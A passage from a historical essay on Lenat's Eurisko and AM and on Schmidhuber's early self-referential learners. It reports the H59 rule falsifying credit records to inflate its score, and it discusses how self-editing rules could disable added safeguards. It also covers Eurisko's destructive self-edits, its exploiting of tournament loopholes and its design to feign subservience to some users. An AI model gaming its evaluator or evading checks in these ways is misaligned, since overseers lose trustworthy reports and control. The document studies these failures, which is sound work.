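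This exaggerates what would have happened in Eurisko, where a rule had to pass its relevance tests before its Worth affected the choice. But a high Worth also made a rule more likely to be studied. In the 1981 log, a task's priority was often the average of the Worths of the unit to be studied and the rule that proposed the task. A unit with a Worth of 26 got a task with priority 363, and one with a Worth of 283 got priority 492. Both figures fit a proposing rule with a Worth of 700. With the same proposing rule, a task to study H59 would have had a priority of about 850, compared with 550 for a rule with a Worth of 400. Since Eurisko had a heuristic for generalising whatever had often succeeded, H59 was a natural candidate for copying. In the toy model, one copy of the signing rule would raise the pair's share of the running time to 59%. Lenat did not report that Eurisko made copies of H59.

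The log also contains a score that was circular even without a parasite. H1 scored each of its conjectures by averaging a statistical measure with a second number, the average of H1's Worth and the Worth of the concept. H1's Worth therefore had a weight of one quarter in the score. If the Worth of a rule using this formula rose from 400 to 999, each of its conjectures would score about 150 points higher with no change in quality. Any heuristic that then rewarded the rule for its conjectures would partly be rewarding it for the Worth it already had.

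### Why Lenat put some code out of reach

Lenat could delete H59, but Eurisko could then write another rule of the same kind. He called this "finessing" the evaluation mechanism and found it particularly hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, which would have included any safeguard he added.

Suppose Lenat had added a heuristic that compared each list of discoverers with the record of the task and removed any rule that had not run. It would have caught a rule that altered only the list, but not one that also added its name to the task record. Another rule might have lowered the heuristic's Worth until the program stopped using it, or edited its condition so that it never applied.

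Eurisko's scoring would favour rules that got past the check, even if no rule was designed to do so. Eurisko produced a great many variants, mostly by small edits whose effects it did not predict. A variant that happened to disable the safeguard would keep its false credits, gain Worth and survive, while one that left the safeguard alone would lose them.

Lenat finally set up a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He did not list what it contained, but H59's method suggests that protecting the scoring code would not have been enough, because H59 changed only the data that code used. To stop such a rule, the protected code would also have to control what can write to a conjecture's list of discoverers, for instance by filling in the list from its own record of which rule was running when the conjecture appeared.

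Even an accurate record of this kind would give some rules undeserved credit. When the variants of H1 repeated its conjecture, they did run and did make it. To deny them credit, the program would have to determine whether the conjecture would have appeared without them, and it can't do that from a list of names. The toy model has the same weakness, since it counts the conjectures that carry a rule's name and doesn't measure what the rule added.

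The protected layer was an exception to Lenat's policy of keeping Eurisko editable, whereas in Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm the part that evaluated changes was fixed from the start. Lenat reported no later case like H59, but he also reported no test of the protection, so it is unknown how well it worked.

### Failures that were not parasitic

Several of Eurisko's other failures also came from its freedom to edit itself, but in these no rule received credit for another's work. In what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. It could identify them by their MyCreator slots. The new heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete, which stopped the purge.

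This was luck, as Lenat acknowledged. If there had been 21 machine-made rules, including this one, and the program had deleted them in random order, on average ten others would have gone first. The rule was also partly right, since all but two of Eurisko's 298 variants of the specialising heuristic had looked no better than the original. Its mistake was to delete every machine-made rule for a fault that only most of them had. H2 was safer, because it checked what each rule had produced and acted only once that rule's Worth was low.

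The project note *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980) describes a heuristic for destroying any unit that forces the program to keep too many statistics, and adds that the heuristic might eventually apply to itself. Eurisko used one body of heuristics for every level, so a rule about units also covered its own unit unless someone wrote in an exception.

According to Johnson, Eurisko also sometimes produced a mutant heuristic that did little except trigger itself, which put the program into an endless loop. Like a parasitic rule, such a heuristic takes up running time, but it needs no credit to keep going, and Eurisko's timing records make it easier to detect.

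Eurisko's edits to its own control code failed for a different reason. They always produced bugs, which Lenat blamed on the program's poor mastery of models of learning and programming. He also described large programs as a kind of unstable equilibrium, in which thousands of parts depend on one another and a random change is far more likely to cause an error than an improvement. Breaking heuristics into short slots had made them safer to edit, but the control loop still had to work as a whole. A fault in the loop was more serious than a fault in one heuristic, because Eurisko needed the loop to run the heuristics that might have detected the fault.

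### Eurisko's damage to its own Lisp system

Lenat gave Eurisko units for 200 common functions of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp that it ran on. About half of Eurisko's own functions also had units, so the program could study and change code much as it did mathematical concepts. Two of the Interlisp functions, EQUAL and EQ, test for sameness. EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory, which is quicker. If a program builds the list (A B) twice, the two lists pass EQUAL but fail EQ.

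Lenat had recorded no connection between the equality tests EQ and EQUAL. Eurisko collected examples of both and conjectured, correctly, that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL. A heuristic then suggested putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL to speed up EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, this worked, because a small bug in Interlisp's EQUAL made it slow when its two inputs were the same object. Programmers fixed the bug at once.

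Eurisko then went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places and EQ with EQUAL in others. Lenat had chosen fairly carefully between the two when he wrote the program. Most changes from EQ to EQUAL were therefore useless, and most changes from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs, because EQ, the stricter test, treats separately stored lists as different even when their contents are the same. A few of the changes improved the program.

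One of Eurisko's very general heuristics was to replace one function with another wherever possible if the second could often take the first's place and used fewer resources. Eurisko derived a Lisp rule from this heuristic, which was to use EQ instead of EQUAL whenever possible. Lenat considered the rule valid, and a programmer would agree, but the rule omits what the programmer knows about when the swap is safe.

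Eurisko also found that the function NCONC could replace APPEND, which joins two lists. APPEND copies the first list, while NCONC saves time by altering the original, so the change affects any other part of the program that uses that list. Eurisko used this pair and the pair of equality tests to define a class of functions that are fast but dangerous. Lenat thought this concept was useful for Interlisp programmers.

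Eurisko did its worst damage after making a correct discovery. It worked out which structures can be EQUAL without being EQ, then defined the class of everything else, which was the class of Lisp atoms, the basic symbols from which lists are built. Once atoms were a concept, the program could apply operations to them, including one that overwrites a structure's CDR. In a list, the CDR is everything after the first element. An atom has no such remainder, and overwriting its CDR destroyed the Lisp environment in which Eurisko was running. Lenat wrote that this was hard to prevent once the program was able to do it.

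Eurisko learned from a less drastic error. It generalised Lisp code by removing conditions joined by AND, which often caused errors when the code ran. Lisp checks the conditions in an AND in order and stops at the first that fails. In an invented example, "x is a list, and the first element of x is a number" is safe because the second check runs only if x is a list. If an edit removes the first condition, the second may run on something that has no first element. Eurisko wrote a heuristic that recommended removing conditions only from ANDs whose order does not matter.

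These edits did improve the measures that prompted them, since EQ is faster than EQUAL and NCONC is faster than APPEND. The program immediately counted the time saved, but the errors might appear much later in another part of the code. H59 had no benefit outside the records it changed.

### Whether H59 cheated

Johnson wrote that H59 "in effect, had learned how to cheat". Lenat called it a strange "bug", and the quotation marks are his. Both descriptions have some merit, but "learned" fits H59 badly, because neither account describes the rule changing its behaviour after Eurisko wrote it. If anything learned, it was Eurisko, which kept raising the rule's Worth.

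H59's behavior can be called cheating because it made Eurisko's records false. H59 had discovered nothing, but its name was added to the list of discoverers. Lenat's scoring was also at fault, since it gave a high Worth to rules whose names appeared on good conjectures, and Eurisko had no rule against adding a name to the list. A rule that produced large numbers of trivial conjectures with high scores would also exploit a poor measure, but the list of discoverers would still be accurate.

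These false records misled Lenat for a time, but to deceive someone normally means to create a false belief on purpose, and nothing in H59 corresponds to a purpose. As Lenat described it, the rule had a condition (a new conjecture has a high Worth) and an action (add this rule's name). It contained no representation of the scoring or of Lenat. A student who copies answers to get better marks would stop if copying began to lower them, but H59 would have kept adding its name even if Lenat had changed the scoring so that each added name lowered a rule's Worth.

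The word might instead apply to the process that kept H59. People call a harmless fly's wasp-like stripes deceptive, though the fly has no plan, because the stripes persist through their effect on predators. H59 similarly persisted through its effect on the evaluator. The comparison is loose, since a fly's markings take many generations of selection, while H59 was among the first rules Eurisko wrote and may have come from a single edit. But it does explain how a rule can look designed to fool its evaluator when nobody intended it to.

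Another part of Eurisko came closer to pretence in the ordinary sense. Lenat gave the program simple models of its users, which it used to guess their professions, interests and patience. He built it to keep the initiative at all times, so it treated a user's request as a high-priority task and never as a command. Some groups, such as AI researchers, enjoyed watching a program stay in control. For others, such as mathematicians, Lenat designed Eurisko to simulate being a subservient program.

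## What Eurisko achieved and how far the record can be trusted

Lenat applied Eurisko to eight fields, including set theory, Lisp programming, chip design and the study of heuristics itself. Its best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a version of the science-fiction game Traveller in which players build and fight fleets of spaceships. Fleets that Lenat and Eurisko had designed won the game's American national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Nearly everything known about these results comes from Lenat, who ran the program, selected from its output and wrote the reports.

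### Designing a fleet

Each player had a trillion credits, the game's currency, to spend on a fleet of up to 100 different ships. More than 100 pages of rules set the costs and limits. Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship, such as armour, agility and type of weapon, each with about ten possible values, which makes roughly 10^50 designs for a single ship. The battles involved few decisions, so the outcome depended mostly on the designs.

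Lenat entered 146 units by hand, describing weapons, kinds of damage, ships and games in general. Together they contained the rules. He also added three heuristics for simulating a battle, which checked whether it was over, predicted the winner from the trend in the two sides' strengths, and detected stalemates. He gave the program a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had used linear programming, a mathematical method of optimisation, and concluded that a fleet much like this one was the best possible.

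Eurisko changed the fleet and tested the new version in simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each. After a battle, it listed the differences between the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner's design. As an invented example, suppose the winner had more ships and thicker armour. One rule would recommend more ships and another thicker armour. Eurisko checked these rules against battles it had already recorded. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth somewhat and tried a very different fleet next.

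Although Eurisko could repeat a battle with one feature changed, it sometimes identified the wrong cause of a defeat. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, and ships that carried them kept losing. Eurisko produced the rule that a weapon with no chance of hitting at some range is probably not worth buying in large numbers. The guns had failed because ships could carry enough armour to make them harmless, but Lenat still thought the rule was good.

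At first Eurisko changed the fleet at random. It then found that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and more armour, and it used these patterns to guide further changes. Its most general finding was that the right choice was nearly always near an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 of the permitted 100 ships, and most of them had an agility of 2, just above the minimum.

Two of the stranger designs came from chance events. In one battle, the only survivor of an awful fleet was a lifeboat that the enemy could not hit in round after round. Eurisko turned this into a rule to include one such ship. A very general heuristic then started a search for something that could destroy the lifeboat, and Eurisko eventually produced a slow ship with no armour, the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator. Players usually ignored this weapon because it did no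 damage to heavily armoured ships, but it was very easy to aim and a lifeboat had no armour.

### The two tournaments

The 1981 tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the weekend of 4 July. It had six rounds, and a player who lost a battle was out. According to Lenat, no one connected with the program had ever played the game. Most opponents brought about twenty large ships with one huge gun each. He described how a typical battle went:

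| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

Eurisko's fleet lost more ships than it sank in each of the early exchanges, but it had far more ships than the enemy. It destroyed the last enemy ship in the fifth exchange.

The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and the next ones resigned within two rounds of combat. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if his own fleet started losing, he would leave only the unhittable ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and then in effect start the battle again. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

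The organisers then changed the rules, including a ban on repairing damaged ships. Lenat later told Johnson that they had announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament, which would not have been enough time for Eurisko in the first year. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of the program's general heuristics about the game still applied. Using its heuristic about near-extremes, Eurisko quickly designed a ship with almost no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet. The 1982 fleet also won, with mostly very fast ships that had no armour, whereas most of the 1981 ships had been slow and heavily armoured.

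The second win is fairly good evidence that Eurisko learned something that carried over to the next version of the game. The evidence would be stronger if Lenat had also started the program from scratch under the new rules and reported how much longer it took.

### Loopholes that Lenat wanted

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" in the game, and did not claim that it had discovered principles of naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship fought on as before. Most ships in the 1981 fleet also carried a single laser that was of no use in combat except to absorb damage, because the rules for distributing damage were unrealistic.

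Lenat was content with this because he wanted to win the tournament. He even thought the game's lack of realism helped. Human players designed their fleets by analogy with real warfare, whereas Eurisko had no common sense and therefore few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

H59 had also exploited a loophole, but in Eurisko's own scoring. The tournament rules defined winning, so a legal fleet that won had done what Lenat wanted, however odd it looked. Worth was only supposed to indicate how useful a rule was, and H59 got a high Worth without being useful. The fleet also had to pass a test outside the program, in San Mateo, where it would have failed if Eurisko had found a flaw in Lenat's simulation instead of in the game.

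To the organisers, however, the fleet was a problem much like H59, because it satisfied their rules but defeated their purpose. They responded by changing the rules. A loophole is a discovery if the people who set the test care only about the result, but a fault if they also care about what the test was supposed to measure.

### Lenat's share of the work

Lenat left Eurisko running overnight on one or more machines. Each morning he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the 1981 win "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, and said neither could have won alone. In his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the rest and occasionally noticed errors that Eurisko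 would have taken a very long time to correct.

The 60/40 split is an impression, because Lenat published no run without his morning selection. He also didn't compare Eurisko with a simpler program that makes random changes to a fleet and keeps whatever wins. He argued that there were too many possible fleets for systematic or random search, but a program that starts from a decent fleet and keeps each improvement doesn't have to try them all. Such a program might well have found the gradual shift from agility to armour. It would have been less likely to find the unhittable ship, because it would have discarded the bad fleet in which that ship first appeared.

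Lenat came closest to such a comparison in a simulation of biological evolution, in which imaginary animals competed and the fittest produced mutated offspring. He reported that the animals hardly improved when the mutations were random and improved quickly when heuristics guided them, but he gave no figures for either condition. One heuristic, for instance, identified which traits tended to change together in improved animals and made those traits more likely to mutate together.

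The figures for computing time are at least plausible. By August 1982, when Lenat submitted his article, the program had used 1,300 hours of processor time on fleets. This total probably covers the preparation for both tournaments. Johnson wrote that Eurisko simulated some 10,000 battles before the first tournament. At two minutes each, the shortest time Lenat gave, they would take 333 hours. Lenat created the unit for the energy gun on 4 June 1981, a month before that tournament. One machine running twelve hours a night for thirty nights would provide 360 hours. So either most of the battles were short or several machines shared the work.

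### Mathematics, chips and other fields

In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory. In about 500 hours it considered another 1,000 concepts. It judged 200 of these interesting, and a person who later inspected them agreed. The 200 included 11 heuristics that Lenat called valuable and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

One of the new heuristics came from Eurisko's experience that multiplying numbers is fast but finding all the ways to factorise a number is slow. The heuristic is to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function if the program will use that function even once. Three of the new slots dealt with common ways for a new function to be dull. It might always give the same result, return its input unchanged, or do the same as the function Eurisko had made it from.

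These are sensible additions, but Lenat admitted that Eurisko had found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that great mathematicians might have left little to find there, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. He also estimated that Eurisko spent about a quarter of its mathematics time trying to make new heuristics and slots. If that proportion held for the 500 hours, the 18 useful results took about seven hours each.

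Eurisko discovered most of the number-theory concepts in its records, but Lenat then "hand-smoothed" them. For example, he replaced a correct but slow method of factorising numbers with an efficient one. The program's final contents therefore don't show what it could have done unaided.

Lenat thought Eurisko did best at the fleet game and chip design. The aim in chip design was to find components for three-dimensional chips, which have several layers of circuits. Eurisko put together devices from regions of metal and semiconductor, worked out how each would behave, and checked whether that behaviour was useful. It quickly rediscovered well-known components such as the MOSFET, a common type of transistor, because Lenat's language for the task could describe them briefly. James Gibbons, the Stanford professor who advised on the project, decided that they were working at too low a level, so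 they switched to designing the paths along which current flows.

Heuristics that favoured symmetry almost immediately produced a small device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time. Lenat made it the basic building block of his chip designs. About one in 500 plausible candidate devices was interesting, and the search took around ten times as long as the work on fleets, so well over 10,000 hours. Not every result was practical. Johnson mentions a new memory cell that, according to Lenat, would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a one-sided band with a half twist.

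Elsewhere the results were modest. Eurisko adapted some general strategies from chess and bridge to the board game Go, but never played it very well. Lenat drew on all these trials to list what makes a field suitable for automated discovery. For example, the field should be little explored, and the program should be able to run experiments in it. He then used the list to explain why Eurisko had done well in some fields and badly in others, but conceded that this was circular, because he had derived the list from the same successes and failures.

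### Checking the tournament story

The best independent evidence comes from Traveller players, who discussed the story on a mailing list in 1995. *HG Starships*, by Munn, Clark and colleagues, collects their messages. Nick Munn had read about Eurisko in a book on nanotechnology and asked whether anyone had published the winning fleets. Mark Clark found the 1981 fleet in the tenth issue of the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, a magazine about the game. The magazine named Lenat as the winner and called the fleet the "most unique", but it did not mention a computer. Another player, Django Upton, posted a list of the ships.

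This list agrees with most of what Lenat wrote about the fleet, but not with all of it:

| Lenat's description | Ships on the players' list |
|---|---|
| 96 ships, 75 of them of the main type | The same numbers |
| Main type with an agility of 2 and heavy armour | The same |
| Many small weapons and few big guns | Seven big guns in the whole fleet |
| One small, very agile and purely defensive ship | Seven small ships with an agility of 6, each with a set of weapons |
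| Ships that needed 99 people and carried 101 | A crew of 131 on the main type, and no crew listed as 101 |

The listed prices total about 1.23 trillion credits, which is over the budget. If the tournament discounted each ship after the first of its class by a fifth, the fleet would have cost 0.998 trillion, almost exactly the budget.

The discrepancies are a reason to be careful with the more colourful details, since the ship list is one of the few ways to check them, but they don't show that Lenat invented anything. He did not say which fleet used the trick with the crew, so it may belong to the 1982 fleet or to one that was only used in simulation. He may also have simplified his description of the small ship.

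Some players could not see how such a fleet had won. Kenneth Hagler thought most of the ships were too clumsy to avoid being hit and their weapons too weak to do much damage. He also pointed out that none of the ships could jump between stars without its external fuel tanks, so an enemy could shoot the tanks off and wait. That would have mattered in a long campaign, but not in a single battle. Hans Rancke-Madsen suggested that the weak weapons served as armour, because the defender could choose which system of a given type a hit destroyed. This fits Lenat's explanation of the useless laser and supports his claim that the fleet exploited the rules on damage.

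Players have also objected, in later online discussions, that the tournament counted a fleet with no working weapons as beaten. If so, an unarmed ship could not have guaranteed a draw, the weapons on the seven small ships may have been there to satisfy the rule, and Lenat's description "purely defensive" would be inaccurate.

There is less evidence for the 1982 win, because the players had no list of the second fleet. The account of how Eurisko stopped competing also depends on Lenat, who told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again in 1983. In the article he submitted in August 1982, a month after the second win, he was still looking forward to the next tournament, so any such threat probably came later.

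On this evidence, Lenat clearly won in 1981 with a very unusual fleet that exploited the rules. How much of the fleet Eurisko designed is much less certain. A ship list can't show who thought of the ships, and only Lenat saw both what the program produced overnight and what he kept in the morning.

### The argument over AM

Scientists had similar doubts about AM. The August 1984 issue of *Artificial Intelligence* published a critique by Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, and a reply from Lenat and John Seely Brown. Ritchie and Hanna accepted that AM's performance was impressive but found its techniques obscure. They saw this as a wider problem in artificial intelligence. Researchers built large, impressive programs but did not always state the theory behind them clearly, so others had no stable base to build on.

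*Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a later blog post, defends Lenat by arguing that critics misunderstood AM because he had described it in informal pseudocode, a mixture of English and programming notation. This partly concedes Ritchie and Hanna's complaint that readers could not tell how the program worked.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown's reply, attributed AM's power to its large body of heuristics, and its limits to its inability to find powerful new ones for the fields it opened up. The paper also emphasized how AM represented its concepts, particularly the close match between Lisp and mathematics.

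Ken Haase, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined both programs in detail and rebuilt parts of them. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traced AM's stall to CANONIZE, one of its most important heuristics. A discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts to form further ones, and CANONIZE did not allow this.

CANONIZE looked for a standard form for a group of objects. When AM had a test for equal lists and a looser test for lists of the same length, CANONIZE built a function that replaced every element of a list with the symbol T. Two lists of the same length, such as (A B C) and (X Y Z), both became (T T T). AM had found a set of standard lists, one for each length, and Lenat named this set "Numbers". AM treated these as just another kind of list, and Haase pointed out that it was Lenat who connected them with the general idea of having the same size.

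The CANONIZE heuristic could recognise only a few ways of grouping objects, based on simple changes to a list such as adding or reordering elements. The lists of Ts had no further structure of this kind, so CANONIZE ran only once in AM's history and could never have made a second leap like the one from sets to numbers. This explanation is more useful than blaming a general shortage of heuristics, because it shows what a better program would have to do differently. Haase was building such a program, Cyrano, but it was not yet advanced enough to test the idea.

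Haase called Ritchie and Hanna's criticisms careful and well thought out, but suggested that they might reflect a difference between theorists and experimentalists. He also credited Lenat with going back to find out why his program had failed, whereas most researchers in the field, he said, dropped a program after showing a few examples.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was less impressed by the follow-up. In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), he noted that Lenat had by then given three different explanations for AM's success and failure. Lenat's thesis had stressed the heuristics, his reply with Brown stressed the representation, and a new paper stressed the program's lack of general knowledge. No one had tested any of these explanations rigorously, so more than ten years after AM, researchers still did not know why it had worked.

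Dietterich proposed a fourth explanation, that AM's basic operations for making concepts produced so many interesting concepts that almost any search would have found some. He cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that applied a set of operations by brute force. It rediscovered addition, multiplication, division, square roots and logarithms, among others, without editing the internal code of its starting concepts. This suggests that a program can get from simple concepts to arithmetic without AM's heuristics or its edits to Lisp code. But Dietterich's list of Shen's results does not include prime numbers or Goldbach's conjecture, so the heuristics may still have mattered for AM's more advanced discoveries.

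### Why Lenat turned to Cyc

In his 1983 article, Lenat was optimistic about Eurisko and planned to concentrate on chip design and on ways for the program to find suitable slots for itself. Four years later, he and Edward Feigenbaum, a colleague from Stanford, gave a different view of what had held AM and Eurisko back. In a passage that Dietterich quotes, they wrote that they had expected the limit to be computing time and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations. Instead, they found that a program needs "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", meaning the ordinary knowledge that people share and rarely state.

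By then Lenat was already working on Cyc, a project to build a huge database of common-sense facts and concepts and a program that could reason with them. In their encyclopedia entry on Eurisko, Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox attribute the move to Cyc to the amount of knowledge that people had to type in for each new field. Lenat's figures support this explanation, since the fleet game took 146 units, mathematics about 200 and Lisp another 200. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat originally intended Cyc to supply knowledge to Eurisko.

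A lack of common sense explains some of Eurisko's failures better than others. A program that knew more about Lisp might not have replaced EQUAL with EQ where this caused errors. But in the fleet game, one of Eurisko's two best fields, Lenat had considered this lack an advantage. And in mathematics, where the program found no powerful heuristics of its own, everyday knowledge would probably have helped little.

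It is also hard to say exactly when Eurisko stalled. For AM, Lenat had counted how many new concepts were good in each batch of a few hundred, so others could see AM's decline, but he published no such counts for Eurisko.

### The recovered source code

For forty years no one could check any of this against the program. In his thesis, Lenat named the files that contained AM and told readers which ones to take "if you want to steal AM". He did not share Eurisko's code in the same way, and in later decades he said he had kept no copy of either program.

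On 24 November 2023, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame was discussing this contrast online and searched for the file names from the thesis. The search led to SAILDART, an archive of old files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. It held Lenat's personal files from his time there, including AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. Earlier searches had found nothing because a password protected the files until Lenat's death in August 2023.

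Another user, seveno4, soon got Eurisko running in Medley, a modern version of the Interlisp system, with "almost no changes" to the code. The version seveno4 published comes with instructions, so anyone can now run it. The Interlisp project's page *What people are saying* also mentions a video that introduces and demonstrates the program.

It is still unclear whether the recovered code includes H59 or the protected layer that Lenat added because of it. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 mentions them. It is also unclear whether this version produced the published results, since Lenat kept changing the program and left the Eurisko files mixed up with others.

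Other files in the archive help to date H59. On 4 September 1980, Lenat wrote to his colleague Russell Greiner that the next step was to get Eurisko to produce some rules automatically. Lenat's log of a run on 20 March 1981 shows that it was doing so by then. The numbered heuristics at the start of that run went only from H1 to H12. The three that Lenat added for simulating battles were H61 to H63, and he was entering units for the fleet game in June. If he numbered the heuristics in order, H59 appeared between late March and the summer of 1981, and an earlier copy of the program would not contain it.

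Even with the right version, a new run would not repeat the old results exactly. Eurisko made many choices at random, including which slot of a rule to change. People also intervened while it was running. After task 118 in the March log, someone, presumably Lenat, interrupted the program and opened two of its heuristics, H12 and H2, in an editor. During the work on the fleets, Lenat decided every morning which heuristics to delete and which to reward, and no one can recover those decisions by running the code.

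## Schmidhuber's first self-referential learners, 1987 to 1993

In his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) drew on Eurisko, Haase's program Cyrano, neural networks and genetic algorithms. He argued that no small set of algorithms can capture what learning is. A learner needs a great many strategies, each suited to particular circumstances, so it has to learn the strategies too. It should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it.

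### Meta-evolution

The idea began in a 1986 practical course, where Schmidhuber and two fellow students used a genetic algorithm to evolve short programs for simple tasks. A genetic algorithm scores a pool of candidates and makes new ones from the better ones by mutation, which changes a candidate at random, and crossover, which combines parts of two candidates. The programs improve, but mutation and crossover stay the same. Schmidhuber found these operations trivial and wanted the system to learn better ones.

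In his scheme, which he called meta-evolution, a second pool holds programs that modify the programs in the first. As an invented example, suppose each program in the first pool is a list of moves through a maze. A program in the second pool might delete any move that the next move reverses. Its reward depends on how well the shortened lists perform. The programs in the second pool need improving too, so a third pool holds programs that modify them, and their reward depends on results in the second pool. The system can keep adding pools without limit.

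The number of runs needed to score a program rises steeply with each pool. Suppose a fair score takes 20 trials. To score one program in the second pool, the system has to run 20 modified lists of moves. To score one in the third, it has to test 20 programs for the second pool with 20 trials each, which takes 400 runs. One program in the fifth pool takes 160,000 runs, or about 44 hours at one second per run.

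Even with more computing time, the system could not tell which modifying programs deserved credit. Suppose one modifying program deletes useless moves and shortens routes immediately. Another rewrites a list of moves as a loop, which makes the route no shorter but lets a later change to one line improve the whole route. If the system scores modifying programs by their immediate results, it discards the loop-writing program. If it waits twenty generations, that program can earn credit, but so can every other program that made changes in the meantime. A third pool could learn to produce more loop-writing programs, but only if its scores reflected what such programs had contributed, which the system could not work out one level down.

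In 1994 Schmidhuber wrote that an additional level "typically just defers the credit assignment problem". He was referring to simpler arrangements, such as a genetic algorithm that tunes a neural network's learning rate, but the same reasoning applies to meta-evolution.

### One language instead of many levels

Schmidhuber came to find the explicit levels unnatural. The thesis also proposed a single self-referential language, in which a program could work on the task, on other programs or on itself. This would merge all the levels into one. He called such systems self-referential associating learning mechanisms and later described the prototypes as an early form of metalearning from reward.

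Schmidhuber implemented a simple language of this kind, which could also extend itself, and put it under pressure to organise itself. He reported no concrete case of self-reference in the results. He thought the available computers were far too weak to make one likely within a reasonable time, and presented the thesis more as a source of inspiration than as a practical guide.

Besides its hardware limits, this design lacked a convincing way to judge changes anywhere in the system by their effect on the whole. Schmidhuber conceded in 1994 that it had come with "no convincing global credit assignment strategy". Meta-evolution at least had a rule for this, rewarding each pool for results in the pool below. That rule doesn't work when all programs share a single language, because no program is below another. If program P improves program Q, Q then rewrites P, and the reward rises, either change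 or both together could be responsible. A faster computer would produce more such changes without showing which to keep.

In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) called his 1987 thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as such a design, because Eurisko, a working program, was writing rules that improved its own search by the early 1980s. The thesis went further in principle, since it set no limit on the levels at which improvement could take place, but it had no results comparable to Eurisko's.

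### A network that can change its own weights

Schmidhuber's next design was a neural network, which consists of units that each hold a number and connections between them. Each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one unit affects another. In a recurrent network, the units' values at one time step feed into the next, so the network can process a sequence of inputs. The weights form the weight matrix, which serves as the network's program. Normally a separate learning algorithm changes the weights, and the network has no access to them.

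Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, gave a recurrent network this access in four steps:

- Special input units receive the network's errors, calculated as the desired output minus the actual output.
- Every connection has an address, written as a string of binary digits.
- A group of "analyzing" units can specify an address, and one time step later another input unit receives the weight of the connection at that address.
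- A group of "modifying" units can also specify an address, while a further output unit, Δ, specifies how much to add to the weight there.

The rule for changing a weight w is

new w = w + Δ · g(d),

where d is the squared distance between the connection's address and the values of the modifying units. The function g is 1 when d is 0 and falls quickly towards 0 as d grows. For example, suppose a connection has the address (1, 0) and a weight of 0.3. If the modifying units hold 1 and 0 and Δ is 0.5, the weight becomes 0.8, and weights at other addresses hardly change. If the units hold 0.9 and 0.1 instead, d is 0.02 and the weight rises by slightly less. Because the effect varies smoothly, a learning algorithm can calculate how a small adjustment to the units would alter the result.

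Binary addresses also let a network address all of its own connections with only a few units. For example, a network with 10 input units and 30 others, in which every unit connects to each of the 30, has 40 × 30 = 1,200 connections, and 11 binary digits are enough to tell them apart. The 11 analyzing units, the 11 modifying units and Δ take up 23 of the 30 units, leaving 7 for the task. If each connection had its own modifying unit, the network would need 1,200 more units, which would add more than a million connections, and those would need units too.

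The network can therefore change any of its weights, including those that control how it selects and changes weights. In terms of the maze examples, it could raise its own learning rate after a run of large errors, or switch to a different way of learning.

### Training the network from outside

At first the weights are random, and so are the changes the network makes to them. A fixed algorithm has to find starting weights from which the changes are useful. Schmidhuber used gradient descent, which calculates how the total error would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If w₁ is a weight at the start of a training sequence, E is the total of the squared errors over all outputs and time steps, and α is a small positive number, then

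new w₁ = w₁ − α · (change in E per unit change in w₁).

The network starts each sequence with a set of initial weights and may rewrite them during the sequence. At the end, the weights it has rewritten are, as Schmidhuber put it, "essentially thrown away". Gradient descent then adjusts the initial weights, and the next sequence starts from those.

| Part of the system | Can the network change it? | Can gradient descent change it? |
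|---|---|---|
| Weights during a sequence | Yes, all of them | Only through the starting weights |
| Starting weights | No | Yes |
| Units, connections and addresses | No | No |
| Rules for reading and changing weights | No | No |
| Desired outputs and the measure of error | No, though it receives the errors | No |
| Gradient descent itself | No | No |

This arrangement resembles the tuned maze learner, but the outer loop adjusts every starting weight, and the inner loop can use any learning method the network can carry out. People still wrote the outer loop, and Schmidhuber considered this unavoidable. "There is no way of making everything adaptive", he wrote, because the system must always favour algorithms that lead to better evaluations and may not change that rule. The network also could not do what H59 did, because it could read its errors but could lower them only by producing better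 outputs.

### What the design showed in practice

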